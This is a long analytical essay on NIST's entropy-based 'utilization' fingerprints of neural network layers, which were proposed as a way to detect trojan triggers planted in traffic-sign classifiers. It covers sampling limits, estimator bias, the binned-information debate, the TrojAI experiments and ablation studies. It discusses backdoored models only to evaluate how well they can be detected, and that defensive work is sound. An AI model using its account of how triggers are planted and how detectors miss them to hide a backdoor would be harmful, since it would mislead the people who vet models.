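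This reply answers the single-picture objection and weakens two of the others. Training rarely leaves a neuron with outgoing weights of exactly zero, and a model with its last layer reversed would produce wrong labels that people would notice long before anyone computed a fingerprint. Hidden scores cannot distinguish a model from its mirror image. This hardly matters for sorting models into clean and poisoned, but it does matter to a tester who wants to know why the model labels stickered signs "yield" instead of something else, because the hidden scores would be the same if the label were different. Although exact zeros are rare, the output depends much more on some neurons than on others, which has to be measured with ablation experiments.

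The case of the disjoint states still fully applies, because it concerns classes. Two classes with equal scores at one measuring point might differ at one of the other 285, but the triangular signs give little reason to expect this. Methods that record which states occurred do not have this problem.

The problem with the bias also remains, but a tester can avoid it by measuring only after the rectifying steps, where a zero means that the next layer receives nothing from that neuron or channel. Shifting a bias and correcting it then has no effect on the score. With this remedy, Premise 2 is reasonable for questions about how varied a network's responses to a class are, but it fails for questions about what the responses are or which label they lead to.

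### A ceiling set by the number of pictures

The remedy does not help with premise 1, where the difficulty is the amount of data. The entropy of a histogram is highest when every recording falls in a different state. With *R* recordings, each state then has a share of 1/*R*, and the entropy is log₂ *R*. The measured entropy cannot be higher than this, however many states the layer can produce.

For the 7,840,000 recordings from the 64-channel ResNet101 layer, the limit is about 22.9 bits. Dividing by 64 gives a maximum normalized entropy of 35.8 per cent. The NIST researchers report 33 per cent for clean pictures of one pedestrian-crossing sign. That is 92 per cent of the highest value that 2,500 pictures could have produced, although on a scale from 0 to 100 it suggests that about a third of the layer is used.

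A layer that used all 2⁶⁴ of its states equally often would not have scored much better. Its 7.84 million recordings would almost certainly contain no repeats, so its measured normalized entropy would be 35.8 per cent, when the true value is 100. If the layer used only 2⁴⁰ of its states, or about one in 17 million, again equally often, about 28 pairs of recordings would match. The measured value would still be 35.8 per cent to one decimal place, when the true value is 62.5.

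The ceiling falls towards the end of the network, where the grids get smaller and the layers wider. ResNet101 consists mainly of four stages of repeated blocks. For the second convolution in each block, at the standard picture size, the limits are:

| Stage | Channels | Grid | Recordings from 2,500 pictures | Highest possible normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 7,840,000 | 35.8% |
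| 2 | 128 | 28 × 28 | 1,960,000 | 16.3% |
| 3 | 256 | 14 × 14 | 490,000 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 512 | 7 × 7 | 122,500 | 3.3% |

The NIST researchers found that average scores in ResNet101 ranged from 0.5 to 30 per cent, with the higher values before the third stage. They might have found the same decline in a network that used all its layers equally well. The fingerprint therefore doesn't show that the late layers have a great deal of spare capacity, because their low scores could result from a limit on the data.

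### States that occur once

In the NIST counts for the pedestrian-crossing sign, the recordings cover the states thinly. The layer produced 5,366,576 different states, of which 4,835,393, or 90 per cent, occurred only once. These states account for 62 per cent of all recordings.

Each of these single occurrences adds (log₂ *R*)/*R* to the entropy, an amount that depends only on the number of recordings. Together they add 14.1 bits. The reported score of 33 per cent corresponds to about 21.1 bits, so roughly two thirds of the measured entropy comes from states that the researchers saw once. The Good–Turing estimate takes the share of single occurrences, here 62 per cent, as the probability that the next recording will be a state not seen before. This figure is rough, because the estimate assumes independent recordings and neighbouring positions in a picture are not independent. It still suggests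 that most of what the layer does on this class is missing from the histogram.

More pictures would keep raising the score. In the curve that the NIST researchers fitted for ResNet101, the average divergence falls by 1.314 bits for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of pictures. Entropy rises by the same amount that divergence falls, so each doubling of the number of pictures adds 0.91 bits of entropy. A doubling would add exactly 1 bit if no two pictures shared a state, and almost nothing if the histogram were close to complete. Averaged over the measuring points, the measurement behaves nearly as it would if every new picture brought only new states, so a score has no definite value unless the number of pictures is specified.

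Schaub and Hotaling noticed that a dense layer in their digit classifiers cannot produce more states than there are pictures. In the last dense layer of their large networks, they counted 60,000 states on 60,000 training pictures. In their published table, the most accurate LeNet-300-100 had layers of 128 and 1,024 neurons and classified 97.58 per cent of the 10,000 test digits correctly. If every test digit produced its own state in both layers, the layer efficiencies would be log₂ 10,000 divided by 128 and by 1,024, or 10.4 and 1.3 per cent, with a geometric mean of 3.67 per cent. Putting this mean and the accuracy into the formula for the artificial intelligence quotient gives 32.69. Schaub and Hotaling report 32.70, with a margin of 0.01. One can therefore predict this network's quotient from its accuracy, layer widths and test set size, without recording any states.

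Premise 1 is much more plausible for narrow layers. The LeNet-300-100 with the highest quotient had layers of 11 and 4 neurons, which have 2,048 and 16 possible states. Ten thousand digits are enough to fill such histograms reasonably well, and the network's efficiency of about 75 per cent describes how it responds to digits. As a rough rule, a layer needs far fewer possible states than there are recordings. With 7.84 million recordings, possible states outnumber recordings once a layer has 23 channels, and the narrowest layers in ResNet101's four stages have 64.

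### Why small samples give low entropy

Entropy calculated directly from observed shares is too low on average, which statisticians call a downward bias. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twice. The true entropy is 1 bit per toss. Half the time the two tosses agree, so the observed shares are 1 and 0 and the calculated entropy is 0. The other half of the time they differ, and the calculated entropy is 1 bit. The average is therefore 0.5 bits. The bias arises because chance tends to make a small sample more uneven than its source, and possible states that did not occur add nothing to the sum.

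The best-known correction, by Miller and Madow, adds

(*K* − 1) / (2*R*)

to the result, where *K* is the number of states that can occur and *R* the number of recordings. The formula is in natural units, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For the two tosses it adds 0.36 bits and raises the average to 0.86.

*K* is unknown for the ResNet101 layer. Using the 5.4 million observed states gives a correction of 0.49 bits and raises the score from 33 to about 33.8 per cent. Using all 2⁶⁴ possible states gives a correction of over a trillion bits, although the layer's entropy cannot exceed 64 bits. The derivation assumes many recordings per state, so neither correction means much here.

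Paninski (2003) found a better approximation of the bias, which holds for surprisingly small samples. He also warned that when data are scarce relative to the number of bins, even "bias-corrected" estimates of information are probably biased, and the usual confidence intervals greatly understate the error. Paninski later proved, in *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples*, that a method exists that approaches the true entropy even with fewer samples than bins, and even as the ratio of samples to bins slowly shrinks to zero. But this proof only describes the limit, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for the 64-channel layer, where the ratio is about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

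Comparing classes at the same measuring point, with the same number of pictures, removes the differences in ceiling, but the bias can still put the classes in the wrong order. The NIST comparison of clean with poisoned pictures has this design. Suppose that half the patches in the pictures of class X are blank sky and all produce the same state, while the other half are spread evenly over the 2⁶⁴ possible states. The true entropy is 33 bits. Class Y spreads its patches evenly over about a million states, for a true entropy of 20 bits. In 7.84 million recordings, the measured entropy would be about 12 bits for class X and 19.9 bits for class Y. Class X would get the lower score despite its higher true entropy, because the measurement captures rare states much less well than frequent ones.

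### The debate over binned information

Researchers had already argued at length over a closely related measure, mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing a layer's outputs reduces uncertainty about the input. The argument began with *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked this quantity for each layer of a network during training. To estimate it, they divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded which combination of bins each of 4,096 possible inputs produced. They repeated the calculation for 50 random starting points. The information about the input rose, then slowly declined during training, and they connected this decline, which they called "compression", with the network's ability to handle new data.

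In an ordinary network, the same input always gives the same output, so the binned mutual information equals the entropy of the binned outputs. With two bins per neuron, divided at zero, it is the entropy of the layer's states. The numerator of the NIST score is therefore a form of binned mutual information, and the objections to binning apply to it too.

Saxe and colleagues raised the best-known objections in a 2018 conference paper, *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They found that the rise and fall depended mainly on the activation function. The declining phase appeared with functions that level off at both ends, such as tanh, but not with max(0, x). In the 2019 journal version, they also reported no evident causal connection between compression and performance on new data.

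Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the binned measure had been tracking clustering. As training brings the outputs for pictures of the same class closer together, more of them share a bin and the entropy drops. In a network with an activation function such as tanh, two different inputs almost always produce at least slightly different outputs, so the exact outputs identify the input. The true mutual information is then infinite for continuous inputs, or constant for a fixed list of them, and training cannot change it. Any rise or fall in the measured value must therefore come from the binning. Shwartz-Ziv reports this result without objection in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a later account of the field.

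A low utilization score in a well-sampled layer means that the network's responses to the class are bunched together. Dividing outputs at zero also avoids a weakness of sorting them into 30 bins. When training increases the weights of a tanh network, the outputs pile up in the outermost bins and the measured information falls, but the outputs keep their signs, so dividing them at zero gives the same result.

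Goldfeld and colleagues also tried two bins divided at zero, on a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. In every layer and throughout training, the entropy was close to the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.21. This is the maximum for 10,000 pictures, so nearly every picture had its own state. They treated the outputs of a whole layer, including all grid positions, as one state, so their states in the convolutional layers are much larger than NIST's. In the dense layer of 128 neurons, the measure is identical to Schaub and Hotaling's, and its value would have been about 10.4 per cent throughout. The whole-layer count did not reflect what the network was learning. After a single pass through the training data, distances between pictures in the dense layers already separated pairs of the same digit from pairs of different digits, and the entropy of individual neurons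 fell gradually as training went on.

Researchers still disagree about where to place the bins. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a single set of bins suits some layers and stages of training but not others. When they placed the boundaries so that each bin received an equal share of the activations, the results changed markedly. With two bins, this method would divide each neuron's activations at their median instead of at zero, so a shifted bias would not affect the score. But every neuron would then fire on half of the recordings by construction, and the score would no longer show whether a neuron is mostly silent.

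Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed some twenty such studies and found that they often only seemed to disagree, because the researchers had used different estimators and so had measured different things. He considers the case against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the case for one. He still sees these analyses as useful for studying the geometry of a network's responses during training, but distinguishes them from tools that explain individual decisions to users.

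*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability Through Conductance-Based Information Plane Analysis* (Dabounou and Baazzouz, 2024) presents a more recent variant, which estimates information from how sensitive a layer's activations are to each input feature instead of from the activations themselves. This sensitivity depends only on the layer and those before it, so reversing the last layer's weights would leave it unchanged too.

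### Width, noise and the choice of pictures

Width affects these measures even in small networks with plenty of data. According to a basic theorem of information theory, a layer cannot hold more information about the input than the layer before it. Geiger describes an experiment in which a layer of 12 neurons came directly after a layer of 2, and the binned estimate was higher for the wider layer throughout training. The estimate was higher because the wider layer had more bins over which to spread the inputs.

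Noise during training can move the score either way. Dropout raised the efficiency of most LeNet-5 networks, but of only 5.59 per cent of Schaub and Hotaling's LeNet-300-100 networks. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, suggest why the number of states need not match the number of things a network represents. If dropout erases half of the neurons in each layer, a network without redundancy keeps only an eighth of its information after three layers, while one that stores its information redundantly can keep half. They therefore expect training with noise to spread what the network represents about an input over several activation patterns. A class could then produce more states because the network encodes the same content in several ways, even if it doesn't distinguish more kinds of picture.

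The pictures may matter most. If a tester ran 2,500 copies of one photograph through the 64-channel layer, the layer could produce at most 3,136 different states, one per grid position, and the normalized entropy could not exceed 18.1 per cent. With 2,500 different photographs, the limit for the same network is 35.8 per cent. Real batches differ from one another less than these two do. The NIST researchers found that the scores shifted in some of the early layers for signs whose colour varied within the class, and they took this to mean that the network encodes such a class in a more distributed way. A simpler explanation is that more varied pictures produce more varied patches, and a network with random weights might well show the same shift.

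## Evidence from traffic-sign classifiers with planted triggers

Premise 3 is that differences in utilization between classes track differences in how the network processes them. This is hard to test on ordinary classes because nobody knows in advance how differently a network processes two signs. A poisoned model partly solves this problem. Its makers know that it labels a sign differently when the trigger is present, so it must process pictures with and without the trigger differently somewhere. If the premise is true, the utilization scores should reflect this planted behaviour, and a tester should be able to distinguish its effect from that of changing the pictures.

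### Dot patterns in small networks

The NIST work began with networks that a web browser can train in seconds. Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski describe a web page for experiments with planted triggers, which they call trojans, in *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks* (2020) and, at greater length, in *Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks Using Interactive Simulations* (2021). The networks sort dots on a plane into two classes, blue and orange. A trigger is a patch inside one class's region where the training dots have the other class's colour. The page offers nine kinds of trigger, which differ in number, shape, size and position.

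The three researchers expected a network trained with a trigger to use more of its states than one trained without a trigger. They reasoned that encoding a trigger as well as the classes takes more capacity, just as an output layer with one neuron can separate two classes but needs more neurons for a third. This claim is more specific than premise 3 because it predicts the direction of the change.

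They measured the change with the modified divergence. A layer of eight neurons has 256 possible states, of which each of the two classes gets 128, so the score works out as

modified divergence = log₂ 128 − entropy = 7 − entropy

A class that always produces the same state scores 7, and one that spreads evenly over 128 states scores 0. For each layer and class, the researchers subtracted the score of the network trained with the trigger from the score of the network trained without it. Because each score is 7 minus the entropy, the difference is how many bits higher the entropy is in the network trained with the trigger. A positive difference means that this network spreads the class over more states or spreads it more evenly.

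The main comparisons used a network with six hidden layers of eight neurons. For both a small and a larger trigger inside the blue region, the difference was above 0.454 for blue and below −0.702 for orange. Bajcsy and colleagues correctly inferred from the signs of these differences that the trigger turned blue dots into orange ones. Another trigger inside a blue region gave similar values, above 0.48 and below −0.769. The differences also grew with the trigger's size. The larger trigger was 2.25 times the size of the smaller one, and its differences were 2.37 times as large for blue and 2.24 times as large for orange. This near-proportionality is the best evidence in the two papers that the differences came from the triggers, although it is based on a single pair of triggers.

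The rise for blue fits the hypothesis, but the fall for orange does not follow from it. The need to encode a trigger among the blue dots is no reason for the orange class to use fewer states.

One trigger gave no clear signal. It covered four regions of a spiral pattern and affected both classes. The researchers reported differences above −0.034 for blue and above 0.035 for orange. They listed several possible interpretations, including "not detectable", and inferred that the trigger was likely in both classes. The inference was correct, but they had placed the trigger themselves. A tester who did not know the answer could not have ruled out a clean network from values so close to zero. The researchers attributed the small values to the spiral, which is so complicated that even a clean network has little spare capacity.

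In all these comparisons, both networks received dots without triggers. But some ordinary blue dots presumably fell inside the patch that the network had learned to call orange, so the planted behaviour was partly active during the measurement. The researchers accept that the network's accuracy on such dots may be below 100 per cent. A clean photograph of a stop sign has no sticker on it, so the same procedure on a sign classifier would leave the planted behaviour inactive. Success on the dots therefore does not guarantee success on traffic signs.

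The web page also lets users remove neurons. In one example, a layer used several states for a single label, and the researchers removed two of its neurons without losing accuracy. This supports using the score as a sign of spare neurons, but it is not evidence about triggers.

### Differences that retraining can produce

Two networks trained on the same dots from different random starting weights get different scores, so a difference between a network with a trigger and one without may not come from the trigger. Bajcsy and colleagues measured this variation on four dot patterns and found an average standard deviation of at most about 0.46. Drawing fresh dots from the same distribution produced a deviation of up to about 0.1.

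If two networks vary independently by 0.46 each, the difference between them varies by 0.46 × √2, or 0.65. Assuming a normal distribution, two clean networks would then differ by more than 0.454 about half the time, and by more than 0.702 over a quarter of the time. The real odds are probably lower, because 0.46 is an upper figure and 0.454 and 0.702 are the smallest differences observed. If both of these differences came from the smaller trigger, the larger trigger would have produced differences of roughly 1.1 and 1.6, which retraining alone would cause much less often. The six layers are not six independent confirmations, since each receives its inputs from the layer before. A training run takes only seconds, so comparing a few dozen pairs of clean networks in the same way would show how often the method detects a trigger when there is none.

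Utilization scores varied five to eight times as much across untrained networks as across retrained ones. With the same dots and layers, different random weights gave very different scores, whereas a score that depended only on the dots would have been the same every time. This comparison is the closest the NIST experiments come to a weight-randomization test, and the scores partly pass it.

The test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed requires more than a standard deviation, which does not show where the trained networks' scores lie within the range of the untrained ones. Suppose trained networks score between 3.5 and 4.5 for the blue class and untrained ones anywhere from 0 to 7. Training has narrowed the range, but a score of 4 still does not indicate that a network has learned anything. The explanation at issue also depends on changes in two scores, a rise for one class and a fall for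 the other, which the researchers attribute to a trigger. They did not look for this pattern in pairs of untrained networks, where it would probably turn up often because the scores vary so much. They did notice that the variation among untrained networks grew with the complexity of the dot pattern, so the data influence the score even when a network has learned nothing.

### Scores found only in poisoned models

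For the 2022 study, the NIST researchers trained 108 sign classifiers. They used four sets of training pictures and three network designs (VGG13, SqueezeNet and ResNet101), and trained each design with no trigger, with a colour filter as the trigger and with a coloured polygon as the trigger. They repeated every combination three times from different random starting weights. Each network distinguished 75 or 95 signs, with 2,500 pictures per sign. A program made the pictures by pasting signs onto road scenes. *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* compares clean and poisoned models only for ResNet101, so its comparisons draw on far fewer than 108 models.

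The only comparison of whole fingerprints used four other models, all ResNet101s with 17 classes, from the fourth round of the TrojAI programme. Reese and colleagues report that the round's 1,008 models were over 99 per cent accurate and that half of them were poisoned. Of the four that the NIST researchers chose, one was clean, one had a filter as its trigger, one had two filters and one had two polygons. The researchers gave all four only clean pictures, as a buyer who knew nothing about a trigger would have to. Each model had its own random selection of signs, so the researchers could not compare the fingerprints cell by cell. They compared histograms of all the scores instead.

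The histograms were very similar, but three ranges of normalized entropy contained scores from poisoned models and none from the clean one: 16.0 to 18.0 per cent, 18.5 to 19.0 per cent, and 29.5 to 31.5 per cent. The scores in the two lower ranges came from the first convolution and the normalization, rectifying and pooling steps around it. Those in the highest range came from the 64-channel layer that the researchers examined most closely and from the normalization step after it. In the model with polygon triggers, some also came from the corresponding two steps one block earlier. The researchers proposed focusing the search for an explanation on these units.

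Four models are too few to support this. If triggers had no effect and one of the four models had no scores in these ranges, it would be the clean model a quarter of the time. The researchers also picked the ranges after looking at the scores. Each fingerprint holds 17 × 286 = 4,862 scores, so a gap could have appeared by chance in many places.

Colour could also explain the unusual scores in the poisoned models. The researchers saw shifts for signs in more than one colour at the first pooling step, in the same 64-channel layer and in the normalization step after it, all of which are among the units that produced those scores. Since the four models had different signs, the poisoned ones may have had signs with a different variety of colours. The researchers themselves suggested that a class made up of, say, red signs and blue signs could similarly cause a detector to report a trigger in a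 clean model.

### One sign with and without a filter

A closer comparison used a poisoned ResNet101 and one sign, the stop sign at a pedestrian crossing. The trigger was Kelvin, an Instagram filter that shifts a picture towards green, brown and orange. The researchers ran 2,500 clean and 2,500 filtered pictures through the model and counted the states in the 64-channel layer:

| | Clean pictures | Filtered pictures |
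|---|---|---|
| Different states | 5,366,576 | 3,734,889 |
| States that occurred more than once | 531,183 | 645,297 |
| States that occurred more than 10 times | 35,047 | 57,985 |
| States that occurred more than 100 times | 1,750 | 3,633 |
| Normalized entropy | 33% | 30.6% |

The filtered pictures produced 30 per cent fewer distinct states, but more states that recurred often. The share of recordings in states that occurred only once fell from 62 to 39 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the filter blurring the pictures and making their colours more alike, so that more patches produce the same state.

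The paper reports 3,633 frequent states both for the filtered pictures and for clean "give way" signs. The figure looks out of place in the table for clean "give way" signs, because those signs produced fewer states than "parent and child" signs at the threshold of 10 but more than twice as many at the threshold of 100. It is probably a copying error in that table and correct for the filtered pictures.

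The drop from 33 to 30.6 per cent looks small beside the variation from retraining. The standard deviation of the scores across three retrained models reached 1.34 points, in the same block of the network, for poisoned models given filtered pictures. The next largest value was 1.11 points, at the first convolution, for poisoned models given clean pictures. A standard deviation calculated from three values is very imprecise. Under the usual assumptions, the true figure could be anywhere from half to six times the calculated one. But 1.34 was the largest of several hundred such values, so the typical variation is smaller.

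Retraining probably did not cause the drop, since both scores come from the same model and any peculiarity in its weights affects both. Scores for different clean signs in this layer also vary little (33.0, 33.2 and 33.6 per cent), even though the backgrounds differed, so a drop of 2.4 points is large by comparison. It is unclear whether the drop would recur in other models. The researchers could have checked this by reporting the two scores separately for each of the three retrained models.

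The scores fell much further at the start of the network. Reese and colleagues report that they were about 10 points lower for filtered pictures in poisoned models than for clean pictures in a clean model. Retraining cannot account for a gap that large. But the first convolution works directly on the pixels, so a change in the pictures would affect it most immediately.

Comparing the states gave a more striking result than comparing the scores. Of the states that occurred more than 100 times, clean and filtered pictures shared only 35, or 2 per cent of the frequent states for clean pictures and 1 per cent of those for filtered ones. The NIST researchers concluded that the poisoned model had "completely independent" states for the two kinds of picture. That is too strong, because frequent states make up only a tiny fraction of the millions that occurred. Even so, 35 is very few. Two clean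 classes had shared many states from the sky, but the filter changes every pixel, including the sky, and most of this overlap disappeared.

### The comparison that is missing

NIST's explanation for the lower scores is that the filter makes colours more alike. This is plausible, but it would apply equally to a model that nobody had tampered with.

The invented sign classifier, with its two neurons A and B, shows how this can happen. It contains no trigger. The clean stop sign in sunlight (*r* = 0.9, *o* = 0.8) produces the state 11 and the one in the shade (*r* = 0.7, *o* = 0.9) produces 10. Suppose a filter dulls the colours and lowers *r* by 0.2 in both pictures:

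| Sign | *r* | *o* | A | B | State | Stop score | Yield score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, filtered | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | stop |
| Shade, filtered | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | stop |

The number of states has dropped from two to one, and both labels are still correct. A tester who saw this drop in a poisoned model would be wrong to attribute it to the planted behaviour.

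To separate the two causes, an experimenter needs both kinds of model and both kinds of picture. The NIST researchers measured three of the four combinations:

| | Clean pictures | Filtered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | measured | not measured |
| Poisoned model | measured | measured |

The 2.4-point drop on filtered pictures is due to the planted behaviour only to the extent that a clean model's score falls less. The result for the 35 common states also needs a clean model as a control. By the researchers' definition, a clean model labels the sign correctly with or without the filter. If its frequent states changed just as completely while its label stayed the same, the change of states could not explain the poisoned model's wrong label.

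The problem is worse for the early layers, because the researchers compared clean pictures in a clean model with filtered pictures in poisoned models. Both the model and the pictures changed, so either could have caused the 10-point fall.

The researchers mention another possible control for later work. A tester could apply the filter to signs for which the poisoned model has no planted behaviour and check that their labels do not change. This would keep the model and the filter the same and remove only the change of label. If the scores for these signs also fell, the filter alone would be enough to explain the drop.

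The coloured polygons would also have made a better test than the Kelvin filter, because a polygon covers only part of the sign and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The researchers trained models with polygon triggers, but their detailed counts are for the filter.

They acknowledged that they had not matched their pictures in pairs, so a clean picture and a filtered one always differed in background and in how the program had placed the sign, as well as in the filter. This matters little for the totals, because both sets of 2,500 pictures drew on a large pool of road scenes. It matters more for the overlap between particular states, since some frequent states may come from backgrounds that only one set contained. With matched pairs, a tester could also follow a single patch of a picture and see which marks the filter had changed.

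The researchers did much of the comparison by eye. They coloured each unit in a diagram of the network according to its score, on a scale from 1 to 31 per cent, and looked for patterns that repeated or broke. A difference of one or two percentage points is hard to see in a diagram of ResNet101, which measures about 2,000 by 20,000 pixels. The researchers chose visual inspection because finding repeated subgraphs in a large network is computationally very hard. But comparing a class in two models of the same design does not require such a search. Each class encoding is a list of 286 numbers in the same order, so a program can subtract one list from the other and compare the result with the variation from retraining.

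### Equal scores for different signs

The two triangular signs are direct evidence against premise 3, even without a trigger. The model gives them different labels, so it must process them differently, yet their utilization scores have the same pattern.

The researchers concluded that classes differ in which states they use, not in how many. This conclusion deserves more weight than the paper gives it, because the filter results agree with it. Applying the filter changed nearly all the frequent states but moved the score by only 2.4 points. In the 64-channel layer, replacing one clean sign with another moved the score even less, by at most 0.6 points among the three signs with published scores. The score thus responded more to a change in the pictures' colours than to a change of sign, the opposite of what someone trying to explain a label would want. Three signs and one filter are a small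 sample, and the scores may not all come from the same model.

Equal scores could still help a tester flag unusual classes. If ordinary classes have nearly the same utilization, and retraining changes it little, then a class that departs from the common pattern stands out, even if the tester does not know what the states represent. But signs in several colours also depart from the pattern, so this test would flag harmless classes too. The NIST studies do not give error rates that would show how often this happens.

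### The verdict of the TrojAI programme

IARPA's final report on TrojAI, published in January 2026, covers the dot and sign experiments. In it, Reese and colleagues conclude that a change in utilization patterns "could become a coarse indicator" of tampering with the training data. The 2022 paper made this claim in almost the same words. Reese and colleagues repeat the earlier comparisons without extending them to more models, and they name the reliance on visual analysis as a limitation. The report is not an independent assessment, since IARPA funded the 2022 study and several of the NIST researchers helped write it.

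The report also justifies its method on the grounds that encoding a hidden class will increase the utilization of some units, but in its example, utilization at the start of the network fell by about 10 points. The report does not resolve this contradiction. Both can be true if the planted behaviour raises the scores slightly and the filter lowers them much more, but then the measured fall is evidence about the filter. A fair test of the original hypothesis would compare clean and poisoned models on the same clean pictures. The 2022 paper gives the variation across retrained models for both groups, but does not report whether their average scores differed.

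Such a test is feasible, because fingerprinting twenty clean and twenty poisoned models would take about 36 hours at the 0.9 hours per fingerprint that the NIST researchers needed with 15 per cent of the pictures. It would show how many poisoned models the scores identify and how many clean ones they wrongly flag. A buyer would need at least these two figures to judge the scores as a detector.

The report identifies two main detection strategies, and utilization is not one of them. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running any pictures through it. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models for comparison, but it is far less effective on large and complex ones. Trigger inversion uses a program that works backwards from the model to find a pattern that sets off the planted behaviour. It takes much more computation,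 but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger.

Trigger inversion also comes closer than utilization scores to explaining a wrong label. Once the program finds a candidate pattern, a tester can add it to clean pictures of a stop sign and see whether the model labels them as something else. If it does, the tester has changed the output by changing its supposed cause. Utilization scores don't provide a pattern to add to the pictures, so a similar test requires intervening on the units that the scores single out and seeing whether the label changes.

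## Whether heavily used units affect the output

Premise 4 is that units with high or unusual utilization affect the output. An experimenter can test this by scoring the units of a trained network, removing them in order of score, and checking whether removing high-scoring units does more damage. NIST's scores describe whole layers, which are too large for this test. In a plain feedforward network, removing a layer cuts the only path from the picture to the label, so it ruins the classification even if the layer produced few states. The relevant experiments therefore score single neurons or channels, in networks other than the NIST sign classifiers.

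### Fixing a neuron at zero or at its mean

To measure a neuron's importance over many pictures, an experimenter fixes its output at the same value for all of them and records how far the accuracy falls on labelled pictures from outside the training set. The result can depend on the value chosen. Suppose a sign classifier has a single hidden neuron

F = max(0, *r* + *o*)

and gives a stop score of F − 1 and a yield score of 0. On the five signs in the first table, F is 1.7, 1.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, so the labels are the same as before: "stop" for the first two signs and "yield" for the rest. Fixing F at zero makes every stop score −1, and the two "stop" labels change. Fixing it at its mean, 1.14, makes every stop score 0.14, and the three "yield" labels change instead.

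Zero suits a neuron that is usually inactive, but F never outputs zero on these signs, so part of the damage comes from giving the next layer an unfamiliar value. Using the mean instead preserves the neuron's average contribution and removes only its variation, yet Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that it did more harm than zero in convolutional networks. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, could not reproduce this in general. In their networks, the less harmful choice depended on the activation function, the training method and the order of removal. Both groups used zero in their main experiments. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* proposes another way of disabling a component and reports that it measures importance better than earlier methods.

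Redundancy, as with the copied neuron C, is a bigger problem than the choice of value. Amjad and colleagues mention an experiment on handwritten digits in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of removing each alone. They therefore used cumulative ablation, which keeps each neuron removed while removing the next.

### Neurons that respond to one class

The best-known dispute about predicting importance from activations concerns class selectivity, which measures how strongly a neuron prefers one class. Morcos and colleagues defined it as

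selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean on all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.6 on stop signs and 0.2 on other signs has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is not utilization, but the reasoning is similar: a neuron with a striking pattern of activity ought to matter.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared the resulting damage with each unit's selectivity for a single class. The two were almost uncorrelated in a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits (rank correlation 0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 object photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers. Mutual information, which also reflects what a unit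 encodes about several classes, gave similar results. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a channel. One channel in their network for recognizing 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. For more than half of the channels in the same layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy by over 10 per cent in at least one class. A channel's selectivity predicted the drop in the worst-hit class well, although it predicted the drop in overall accuracy poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found.

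When a channel is removed, some class will always be hit hardest, even if the removal only changes labels at random, so the size of that drop needs a control. As a control, Zhou and colleagues erased random combinations of channels, which generally damaged single classes less than removing individual channels did. They also tested, on new networks, whether a simple classifier could use a channel's selectivity for each class to predict which class its removal would damage most. The classifier was right in 38 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.3 per cent for guessing evenly among 365 classes.

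This is encouraging for utilization in one respect, because NIST also computes its scores class by class. But selectivity compares a neuron's activity on one class with its activity on the others and identifies the class it responds to most strongly. A layer's utilization score on stop signs doesn't compare classes or show which one the layer responds to most.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a simpler predictor, the sum of the absolute values of a channel's weights, was related to both overall damage and damage to single classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates its importance. Reading weights requires no pictures and takes almost no time, so a utilization score would have to predict damage better than this baseline to justify hours of recording states.

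Later work questioned whether networks need selective neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity and found that they do not need to learn selectivity and sometimes work better without it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing single units from a finished network cannot show whether networks need selectivity. Explaining a network's decisions, however, requires studying the finished network. The place classifier relied on its bed channel, even if another network could have worked without one.

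### Removing neurons in order of entropy

The most direct test of premise 4 is a longer version of the study by Amjad and colleagues. There, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, marked each neuron's output as on or off, with the threshold at zero for neurons that use max(0, *x*), as in NIST's procedure. A neuron that fires on a share *p* of the pictures has an entropy of

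*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit if it fires on half of the pictures and zero if it fires on all or none.

Neuron entropy sets an upper limit on NIST's layer score. The entropy of a layer's joint states can never exceed the sum of its neurons' entropies, so the layer's normalized entropy is at most the average neuron entropy. If neurons rarely switch on or off, the layer must have low utilization. However, high neuron entropy does not guarantee high utilization. Two identical neurons that fire on half of the pictures have 1 bit each, but together they produce only two of four possible states, for a normalized entropy of 0.5.

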